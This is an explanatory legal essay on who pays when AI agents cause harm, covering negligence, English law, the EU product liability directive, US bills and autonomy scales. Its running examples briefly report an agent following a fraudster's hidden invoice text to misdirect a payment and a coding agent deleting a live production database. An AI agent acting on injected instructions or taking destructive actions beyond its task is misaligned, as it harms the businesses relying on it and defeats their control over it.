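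Courts reject claims from people who have no contract with the defendant for a different reason, because one careless act can cause financial losses that spread almost without limit. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, forced thousands of residents out of their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that those businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. Some had suffered badly, but the court saw no workable way to separate them from their suppliers, their employees and everyone else who lost money as a result of the businesses' losses.

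Neither reason is entirely convincing in the invoice case. The client never had a chance to bargain with the builder or the developer. Its loss was also a single sum that fell on one company, so a court could easily limit the liability. The concern about unlimited liability is more serious for a developer whose model runs in many agents, because one flaw could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day.

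The rule also has exceptions, which differ between states. Florida's Supreme Court confined it to product liability in 2013, although a claimant there must still establish a duty of care. The exceptions that matter most for agents are these:

- **Professional services.** Many states let clients sue accountants, lawyers and some other professionals for careless work that costs them money, even if they also have a contract.
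- **False information.** American law also allows some claims for negligent misrepresentation, the basis of the Canadian case over Air Canada's chatbot, when the loss is purely financial.
- **A special relationship.** In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor was slow to renovate an airport building, and a restaurant there lost business. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but California's Supreme Court let it sue, largely because the work was meant to benefit the restaurant and the loss was plainly foreseeable.
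- **Damage to other property.** If a defect damages something other than the product, the claimant can recover for that damage and usually for the financial loss that follows from it.

The client's negligence claim against the accounting firm can therefore survive, although some states would limit the client to a contract claim, especially those that do not count bookkeeping as a profession. The product liability claims against the builder and the developer fail. In negligence, the client's best argument against the builder relies on *J'Aire*, because the builder sold software for paying clients' bills, and a misdirected payment hurts the client most directly. But the restaurant in *J'Aire* was one identifiable business in the building under repair, and the software builder has probably never heard of the client. The argument is even weaker against a developer that sells a general-purpose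 model. The result is the same whether the agent misread the invoice or followed a fraudster's hidden text.

Whether product liability covers deleted data is less certain, because the data might count as damaged property. American courts have disagreed about this in insurance cases. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of computer settings in a power cut as physical damage. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. A company in PocketOS's position would rely on the Arizona case, since damage to its property would let it claim for the resulting loss of business. Its customers would find it harder to claim, because they did not own the database.

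### English law and assumed responsibility

English law reaches similar results. In the standard example, *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor's workers carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the melt that the power cut ruined and £400 for the profit the factory would have made on it. It refused £1,767 for four more melts that the factory could not start while the power was off. That loss was just as foreseeable, but it did not follow from damage to the factory's property.

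Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't cover purely financial loss. The Act covers death, injury, and damage of more than £275 to property intended for private use. It defines products as goods and electricity, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers software supplied over the internet.

The main exception is assumed responsibility. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), someone who takes responsibility for a statement or task, knowing that another person will reasonably rely on it, can owe that person a duty to avoid causing financial loss. In *Henderson v Merrett* (1994), the House of Lords confirmed that the duty covers services and can exist alongside a contract. The accounting firm clearly assumed responsibility for the client's payments, unless their contract excludes it.

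The builder is much less likely to have assumed responsibility to the client. In the leading judgment in *Henderson*, Lord Goff gave the example of a construction project in which the owner hires a main contractor, who hires a subcontractor. The subcontractor does not ordinarily assume responsibility to the owner, because the parties have chosen to set their liabilities through a chain of contracts. The client, the accounting firm and the builder form a similar chain. The answer might change if the builder dealt with the client directly, for example by promising that its software would catch fraudulent invoices.

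The accounting firm's client might also cite *White v Jones* (1995). In that case, a solicitor failed to prepare a man's new will before he died, so his two daughters lost the inheritance he had intended for them. The House of Lords let them sue the solicitor, partly because the only other possible claimant, the man's estate, had lost nothing. The accounting client is in a better position than the daughters because it can sue the firm under their contract. It may not recover its full loss if the firm is insolvent or the contract caps the firm's liability, but an English court is unlikely to make the builder pay for that reason alone.

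### What the EU directive covers

The EU has dealt with the question of software by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability directive and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording would have excluded products first sold on that day, an error that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, but an AI system that changes substantially after 9 December 2026, through an update or its own continued learning, counts as a new product from the time it changes.

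The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a chatbot's bad advice may fall outside the directive. When an agent deletes files, however, the running software itself causes the damage. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

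More than one company can be liable for the same agent. In the invoice case, the builder would be the manufacturer of the agent and the developer the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the victim can collect the whole sum from either company, and the two can then divide the cost between themselves. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the builder's design or instructions. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it puts an agent into service after changing its purpose or performance in a way that the original manufacturer had not foreseen and that increases the risk. None of these companies can exclude or cap its liability to the victim by contract.

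Those rules are generous, but they cover only certain victims and losses. According to the final text from the Council of the European Union, only a natural person (a human being) has a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim. The damage must be death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the product itself; or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data the victim uses for professional purposes, even if the victim also uses that data privately. Under the preamble, pure economic loss does not by itself give rise to liability.

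The table assumes that the victim can prove a defect.

| What the agent did | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Paid $400,000 of a client company's money to the wrong business | None, because the claimant is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| Sent €2,000 of a consumer's savings to a fraudster | None, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deleted a company's production database | None, because the claimant is a company and the data is professional |
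| Deleted a freelancer's only folder of client work and family photos | None for files used for work, but compensation for purely private ones |
| Deleted a family's private photos, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Moved a patient down a surgery list, causing injury | Yes, including lost earnings |

Treating savings as "property" that a fraudulent transfer destroys would make the exclusion of pure economic loss almost meaningless, although a consumer who argued for it would not be making an absurd claim. The provision on data comes closest to an exception. The Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) describes the cost of lost or corrupted data as a purely financial loss that victims will now be able to recover. However, a victim who can retrieve the files from a backup at no cost may not have suffered any loss.

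Smaller private losses become easier to recover. Under the old rules, victims had to bear the first €500 of any property damage, but the new rules remove this deduction (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### Proving a defect under the directive

For victims it does cover, the directive removes several difficulties of a negligence claim. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is safety, not fitness for use, so an agent that is merely bad at its job is not defective in this sense. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, its interaction with other products and its cybersecurity. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The defence that nobody could have predicted the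 agent's act is therefore much weaker than in negligence. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe by listing warnings.

Manufacturers have traditionally not been liable for defects that arose after sale. Under the directive, they remain liable as long as the product is within their control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs an agent on its own servers could have that control for as long as anyone uses the agent. It can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe, but not for the owner's failure to install an update it supplied.

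The rules on evidence help victims most. A victim who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents that explain the evidence clearly, and the court can protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also request evidence from the victim.

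The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes some of this in certain situations:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Leaving out legally required logging counts as breaking such a rule.
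- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the victim shows that the presumed fact is likely. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. That defence would not work well for prompt injection, because the weakness is well known and the difficulty of fixing it is not a defence.

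The directive's rule on third parties also helps people harmed by hijacked agents. If a product is defective, the manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because an outsider's act contributed to the damage. The directive gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. In an English or American negligence case, by contrast, the parties might spend much of their time arguing over whether the attacker broke the chain of causation. Under the directive, the victim must still show that the weakness made the agent less safe than people are entitled to expect. Since every current model is vulnerable to some degree, a court might decide that the public can't expect perfect resistance but can expect a limit on what a hijacked agent is able to do. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the compensation or rule it out.

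### Which countries have adopted it

A directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and many governments have been slow to pass it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other member states had draft laws, and seven had taken only first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

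Germany has since passed its bill. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the bill passed that week. App makers in Germany will be liable from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but its proposed start date of 1 January 2027 is more than three weeks after the 9 December deadline. Austria had consulted on a draft by 12 November, but Januschewsky reports that the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, although it is outside the EU.

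If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts in that country must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and victims may have a claim against the state for failing to act.

The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive mostly forbids stricter or milder rules. However, it lets countries remove the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and Finland will continue to exclude it. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish bills use softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make it easier for victims to use the presumptions. The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive allows this wording.

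### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of the victims the product directive leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims, such as negligence, brought by companies as well as individuals. It did not limit claims to particular kinds of damage, so it would have covered pure economic loss wherever national law already did.

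Its main addition was a presumption of causation. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the loss. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system, the court would have presumed that it did, unless the defendant proved otherwise. This would have helped the client whose evidence shows only a 50% chance that a more careful developer would have prevented the error. For AI outside the EU's high-risk categories, such as an agent that pays ordinary bills, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

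The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, even before a claimant had sued. Courts would have presumed that a company that refused had breached its duty of care.

The effect on financial losses would have varied by country. French law compensates them in principle if the claimant proves fault, damage and causation. The main German rule on negligence protects life, health, property and similar rights but not wealth as such, so a presumption might not have helped a German client that had lost only money, because it had no claim under that rule.

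The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. That Act regulates companies and fines them but gives victims no right to compensation, so it doesn't solve the client's problem. The charger isn't the best example of the need for new rules, because the new product directive already covers a fire in someone's home. A business that loses $400,000 to a wrong payment has a better argument for reviving the proposal, provided that its national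 law compensates financial loss.

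## Dividing liability by role and by the agent's autonomy

Under existing law, a court considers the claims against the accounting firm, the application builder and the developer separately, and each company has good reason to blame the others. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), American courts have few precedents on which of them should pay when an agent causes harm. Tiered liability would settle more of this in advance. Who is liable, or how strictly, would depend on role (what each company did and controlled), autonomy (how freely the agent acted) or the size of the harm.

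### The AI LEAD Act

The best-known American proposal to divide liability by role is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. The Act would classify every AI system as a product, which would end the argument over whether software can be one. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system. This covers the company that trained the model and almost certainly the application builder, because a bill-paying agent is itself an AI system. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, such as the accounting firm.

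A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. It would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken reasonable care. Bexis (2025), on the Drug and Device Law Blog, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This omission would matter little to victims, since the category rarely applies to language models. The bill's definition of "design" would help them more. It includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that an agent's strange behaviour was never part of its design.

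A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer in only two situations. One is when it substantially modifies the product, which means deliberately changing the product's purpose or how it works in a way the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. The other is when it intentionally misuses the product, contrary to its intended use. In all other cases the deployer can ask the court to dismiss it from the lawsuit, and the court must agree if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay.

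If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer can owe everything the developer would have owed. The deployer may then claim the money back from the developer, but that claim is worth little against a bankrupt company. A business would therefore have a reason to check, before buying an agent, who made it and whether that company could pay.

In the invoice case, the court would probably have to dismiss the accounting firm from the lawsuit. The firm used a bill-paying product to pay bills, and leaving the spending limit blank is neither a modification nor a misuse, even though it is one of the main reasons the firm looks careless. PocketOS could make the same argument, because it did not modify its coding agent by storing a powerful token where the agent could find it. The bill's test works better for chatbots than for agents, because a chatbot's behaviour comes mostly from its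 maker, while the damage an agent can do depends heavily on the access its deployer gives it. The firm's client could still sue it for breach of contract or under state negligence law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

The bill also defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", which would remove the biggest obstacle to product liability claims over payments. The client may not benefit, however, because the bill gives the right to sue only to the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". In federal statutes, "individual" usually means a human being, so a company that lost $400,000 might not be able to sue, while a consumer who lost $2,000 could.

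Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argue that AI companies often put speed to market ahead of safety and would design safer systems if they had to pay for the harm their systems cause. Critics find the bill's standards vague or fear that it would discourage innovation, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law if the victim sued afterwards, which raises questions of fairness.

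The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* lists no later step. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, became cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Its division of liability may outlast it, since a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 treats deployers in much the same way, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Other federal proposals are narrower or concentrate on one party. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, published in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking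 would cover both developers and those who operate agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). State bills vary even more. Some would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

### Liability along the whole chain

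The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures that would keep deployers as defendants. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the full text by Tsalidis, covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models capable of serious harm if nobody controls them. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning, prompt-writing and configuration do not count as alterations, so an application builder's work in turning a model into a bill-paying product would not release the developer from liability.

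If the model is defective, the developer, distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable, provided that each one's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, so the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them. The court then divides the cost among the defendants. It must consider how much each company contributed to the model's behaviour and to the defect, what information it had about the risks, and how close its conduct was to the harm. A company that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others.

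These rules apply only if the model itself is defective. In the invoice case, the clearest failures are the missing confirmation step and the blank spending limit, both outside the model. The bill requires courts to consider whether people could realistically oversee and stop the model, but the developer could answer that its model supports approval steps and that the builder left them out. If the court agreed, nobody would be jointly liable under the bill, including the builder and the firm.

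Tsalidis also leaves "harm" undefined and otherwise keeps each state's product liability law, so the economic loss rule would presumably still apply. The client could then fall outside both bills. The AI LEAD Act covers financial loss but may not cover claims by companies. The model bill does cover those claims, but probably not when the loss is purely financial.

### Tracing culpability through a causal graph

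Whichever rule applies, a court must still work out how much each company contributed to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a method for this in *Operational Agency*, and worry that an agent's own choices can hide the human decisions behind them. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a general and lawful instruction, the developer can say it supplies a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents.

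Their method starts with three observable features of the AI system, which serve as evidence about the people behind it:

- **Goal-directedness**, meaning how the system pursues objectives, stands in for intent.
- **Predictive processing**, meaning how it anticipates results, stands in for foresight.
- **Safety architecture**, meaning its built-in safeguards, stands in for the standard of care.

The court would then place these findings in a causal graph, a diagram of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another. The graph is meant to help the court divide culpability among developers, companies that fine-tuned the model, deployers and users. The AI appears in the graph but gets no legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the AI to the human choices that shaped it.

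A graph of the $400,000 payment might run from the developer's training to the misread invoice, the payment request and then the transfer. The builder's missing confirmation step and the firm's blank spending limit would join the path at the points where a confirmation or a limit could have stopped the payment. In version B, the fraudster's hidden text would join where the agent reads the invoice.

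This would help a judge see who could have prevented the loss, and when. Because the method supplies evidence and not a new right to sue, it could work alongside negligence law or either bill. It is less helpful for setting percentages of blame, since two experts could agree on every link in the graph and still disagree on whether the firm deserves 50% or 70%. The stand-in for intent also needs caution, because an agent that persistently pursues a goal may show what its training rewarded, but that is weak evidence that the developer wanted this particular result.

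### How contracts move losses between companies

Companies can change how they share liability by contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's liability, a cap limits how much one company can claim from another, and a disclaimer excludes responsibility for certain losses. These terms generally bind only the companies that agreed to them.

Suppose the client recovers its full $400,000 from the accounting firm, and the builder's fair share is $120,000. If the builder's terms cap its liability to the firm at $12,000, the firm can recover only that amount and must bear the other $108,000 of the builder's share. If the client instead recovers the $120,000 directly from the builder, and the firm has promised the builder an indemnity, the builder can recover that amount from the firm. In both cases, the terms don't change how much the client receives.

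Victims are not fully protected. The client is bound by any valid liability cap in its own contract with the firm, and in England the chain of contracts may mean that the builder owes the client no duty. If the firm is insolvent, the builder may also have to pay the client and recover nothing under the firm's indemnity.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies agree on such terms. The firm sets the spending limit and chooses which mailboxes the agent reads, and bearing the loss gives it a reason to do both carefully. The case is much weaker for errors inside the model, which the firm can hardly influence. According to Tsalidis, frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies that have little ability to test the model or prevent the harm.

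The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a deployer's rights or "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability. Courts would have to decide how low a liability cap could be, and the Act does not mention promises to indemnify developers. The model bill would void any promise to indemnify a frontier developer, but an application builder that uses someone else's model could still demand an indemnity from its own customers. Much of the loss could therefore still fall on small deployers.

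### Dividing the $400,000

Suppose the client sues all three companies in negligence, in a place where it can recover financial loss from each of them. The court finds the accounting firm 50% at fault, the application builder 30% and the developer 20%. The client recovers everything if all three can pay, but the choice of rule matters if one of them cannot.

Under several liability, unlike joint and several liability, each company owes only its own share. In the table, an insolvent company is assumed to pay nothing.

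| | All companies can pay | Firm insolvent, several liability | Firm insolvent, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm (50%) | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Application builder (30%) | $120,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Developer (20%) | $80,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| **Client recovers** | **$400,000** | **$200,000** | **$400,000** |

The last column assumes that the builder and the developer divide the firm's missing $200,000 in proportion to their fault, 3 to 2. The client can collect all $400,000 from the developer without waiting for that division, and the developer must then try to recover $240,000 from the builder.

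When the accounting firm goes bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the developer pay twice its share, even though it may never have heard of the firm. Under several liability, the client loses the firm's unpaid share, although the client did nothing wrong. Most people would probably rather have a careless company take that risk than an innocent victim. The developer's best reply is that the client chose the accounting firm and could have asked whether it was insured. That is a fair argument against a business client, but not against a stranger whose files an agent deletes.

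The result depends heavily on where the client sues. English law makes companies liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. California does the same for financial losses, but Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence cases. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant that is more than 50% responsible, so the client would recover $200,000 in Texas.

The AI LEAD Act is unclear on this point. Durbin and Hawley say in their summary that a developer and a deployer may be jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm, but the bill itself makes each jointly and severally liable only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which looks much more like several liability. Read literally, the bill would leave the victim to bear an insolvent deployer's share, even though it makes the deployer liable in place of an insolvent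 developer.

Some states let the jury assign fault to a criminal who is not in court. If the jury in version B assigned 60% to the fraudster and reduced the companies' shares to 20%, 12% and 8%, the client would recover at most $160,000 under several liability, even if all three companies could pay. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment avoids this by making a defendant that failed to guard against a specific crime responsible for the criminal's share as well. That seems the better rule for prompt injection, since a firm that should have checked a new payee to prevent fraud should not owe less because the fraud happened.

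The client's own fault can also reduce what it recovers. Suppose it ignored a warning from its bank, and the court assigns it 20% of the fault, leaving 40% for the firm, 24% for the builder and 16% for the developer. The client can recover at most $320,000. If the firm is insolvent, the client recovers $160,000 under several liability and $320,000 under joint and several liability. Some states would make the client bear part of the firm's missing share, in proportion to the client's fault, leaving it with about $267,000.

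In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, the client would usually recover nothing in negligence, because these states still apply contributory negligence, under which any fault by the claimant normally defeats the claim. A contract claim may avoid the problem. If the firm guaranteed that each payment would reach the right company, an English court would generally not reduce the damages for the client's carelessness.

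All these calculations assume that a court can identify what each company contributed, which is much harder when many agents cause the harm together.

### A five-level scale of autonomy

Courts assign percentages of fault only after something has gone wrong. A scale of autonomy could tell companies in advance roughly how much responsibility they are taking on. Soder, Smakman and colleagues first proposed such a scale in a 2024 workshop paper. They developed it in Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank. An agent's level depends on how broad its functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside systems. As the user's control decreases, more of the liability moves to the companies that made the agent:

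- **Levels 1 and 2.** The agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user remains mostly liable.
- **Levels 3 and 4.** The agent makes more advanced decisions, and liability begins to move to the companies that enabled it to do so.
- **Level 5.** The agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and those companies bear more of the liability.

The scale has only two groups, "developers" and "users". Developers include everyone who supplies the model, the software around it or other parts of the agent, so the application builder and the model's developer both belong to this group. The accounting firm is a user. Interface thinks an effective system would often hold all the developers jointly responsible, because victims cannot easily find out which company had the most control.

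The brief is inconsistent about where liability starts to shift. In its summary, the shift begins at level 3, but in a later passage users are in charge up to level 3 and liability moves away from them only at level 4. An agent that pays small bills on its own and asks for approval to pay large ones could easily fall near that line, so the difference might decide who pays.

Interface hopes the scale would also make products safer. If the law required more care for level 5 agents, companies might prefer to sell level 3 or 4 agents that require approval for financial transactions. But a company could add approval requests mainly to shift liability to its customers, who might soon click "yes" without reading them.

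### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The scale draws on British law for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it and it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. While an authorised system is driving, the person who could take over, the "user-in-charge", is generally not guilty of offences arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding. They still have other duties, such as making sure the vehicle is insured, and must take control if the vehicle signals them to with adequate warning.

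The company responsible for the authorised vehicle faces regulatory action for such offences. The regulator can fine it or suspend the vehicle's authorisation, but the company doesn't simply take the driver's place in a prosecution. Interface's description of the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable is therefore less accurate.

A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for accidents. When an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money from whoever was at fault. The Act covers death, injury and property damage, so a version for AI agents with the same limits would not help the client recover its $400,000.

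These laws support the principle that liability should depend on who has control, but they are a weak precedent for five levels. The 2024 Act mainly distinguishes vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves from those it hasn't. It has additional rules for journeys without a user-in-charge, but it does not reduce a driver's liability step by step as the technology improves. There is also little evidence of how well the Act works, as Interface acknowledged in 2025. At that time, the British government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

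### Why agents are harder to classify than cars

A deployer can often make an agent more autonomous by changing a setting, whereas a car's owner cannot make the car self-driving that way. Suppose the builder's product requests approval for every large payment, and the accounting firm switches this off to save time. If liability simply moved to developers as autonomy increased, the firm would reduce its own liability by removing a safeguard, and the builder that had provided the safeguard would pay more.

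Interface recognises this danger, warning that users might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents if they expected to be "off the hook". It would reduce users' liability without eliminating it, so they would still have to take care in deciding whether to use an agent, choosing one and overseeing it. Similarly, under Britain's 2018 Act, the person in charge of a car cannot claim for an accident wholly due to their own negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate. Leaving users with some liability is a good answer to the danger, but it makes the scale less important. If liability depends on who chose the autonomy and whether that choice was reasonable, a court is mostly asking the same questions as in an ordinary negligence case.

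An agent's autonomy can also change from task to task. The bill-paying agent might read invoices on its own, request approval for payments above $10,000 and then open a supplier account that nobody had anticipated. A court would learn very little from a single autonomy level for the whole agent, so it would have to classify the action that caused the harm.

Interface draws a partial answer from cars that hand control back to the driver. An agent's request for approval could similarly return responsibility to the user, but only if the user can intervene. An employee who clicks "approve" on a screen that does not show the destination account has very little control.

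Legal responsibility does not always depend closely on how much control the nearest person had. Mukherjee and Chang discuss an Uber self-driving test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company and instead charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators blamed the crash mainly on the driver's failure to watch the road. But the case shows how responsibility can fall on the person who was supposed to supervise a system, even though others designed it and decided how it would operate.

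Interface concedes that researchers have no reliable way to measure an agent's autonomy. Any measure would have to account for the agent's abilities, tools and limits, and how people work with it. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute avoids some of this difficulty by using autonomy to decide which safeguards are appropriate. For a model that works interactively with a person, a court would consider whether someone could approve each action. For a supervised model, it would look for live monitoring and the ability to intervene. For a model that acts alone, it would look for fixed limits, continued monitoring and a way to stop it. A safeguard that nobody could realistically use would not, by itself, prevent the court from finding the model defective. This seems a better use of autonomy than shifting liability from one party to another when autonomy reaches a certain level.

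Another difference is that the authorisation for a self-driving car specifies the locations and circumstances in which it may drive. A general-purpose agent may have no such limits, and its task can change unexpectedly. The coding agent at PocketOS began with a routine job in a test environment and ended by deleting the live database, so an autonomy level based on its original task would have been misleading.

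Interface accepts that cars operate in a more limited environment than agents, and that no authority approves agents before people use them. It concludes that users must be more careful in choosing agents, and that developers must tell users clearly what the agents can do and how safe they are. It leaves open whether level 5 agents should need official authorisation for some high-risk or open-ended uses.

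Deployers and platforms can create some of the missing limits. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers, and never more than $50,000, has a narrow operating domain even if nobody supervises it. This can be hard to see on the five-level scale, which combines autonomy and action-space, while IMDA treats them separately. In the invoice case, whether the agent was at level 3 or level 4 matters less than who left the spending limit blank and whether the builder's product let the firm do so without a warning.

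## Strict liability, with or without a threshold of harm

Under strict liability in its purest form, the client would have to prove only that a company's AI caused the loss. The court would not have to investigate fault by finding out who left the spending limit blank. Several American proposals would apply this rule to AI, some only to catastrophes. The main argument for it is economic.

### The economics of care and activity

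In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board, and sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Courts rarely put figures into this formula, B < P × L, but it roughly describes what negligence law requires of a company.

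Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing outsiders a $10 million loss, and a precaution costing $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm (the chance of the loss multiplied by its size) from $200,000 a year to $100,000. A company that leaves it out is negligent, because spending $30,000 would have reduced expected harm by $100,000. If the company takes the precaution and the loss happens anyway, it owes nothing under negligence law, so the victims bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm, which the company would bear under strict liability.

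The company would take the precaution under either rule, since under strict liability skipping it would raise the compensation it expects to pay from $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the rules lead people to do different amounts of a risky activity. Suppose the deployment is worth $60,000 a year to the company before it pays for the precaution.

| Yearly effect of going ahead | Negligence | Strict liability |
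|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Precaution | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Compensation the company expects to pay | $0 | −$100,000 |
| **Company's result** | **$30,000** | **−$70,000** |
| Victims' uncompensated loss | −$100,000 | $0 |
| **Result for everyone together** | **−$70,000** | **−$70,000** |

The deployment does more harm than good under either rule, but only strict liability gives the company a reason to drop it. If the deployment were worth $200,000, the company would go ahead under both rules, and strict liability would change only who bears the loss. This assumes the company can pay. A company with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it would skip the precaution and deploy anyway.

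Negligence law also gives weaker incentives when carelessness is hard to prove. If victims could prove only one time in ten that a company had skipped the precaution, the company could expect to pay $20,000 for skipping it, which is less than the precaution costs. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes this argument about frontier AI, where a few companies hold the evidence of design and training choices. Under strict liability, victims need that evidence only to prove causation.

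The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to place each loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. He and Jon Hirschoff later suggested that a court applying strict liability can ask who was best placed to compare these costs and act on the comparison, without working out the right precaution itself. That is the developer when the harm comes from a flaw in the model's training, but the accounting firm when it comes from a blank spending limit. The economic case therefore does not support making developers pay for everything.

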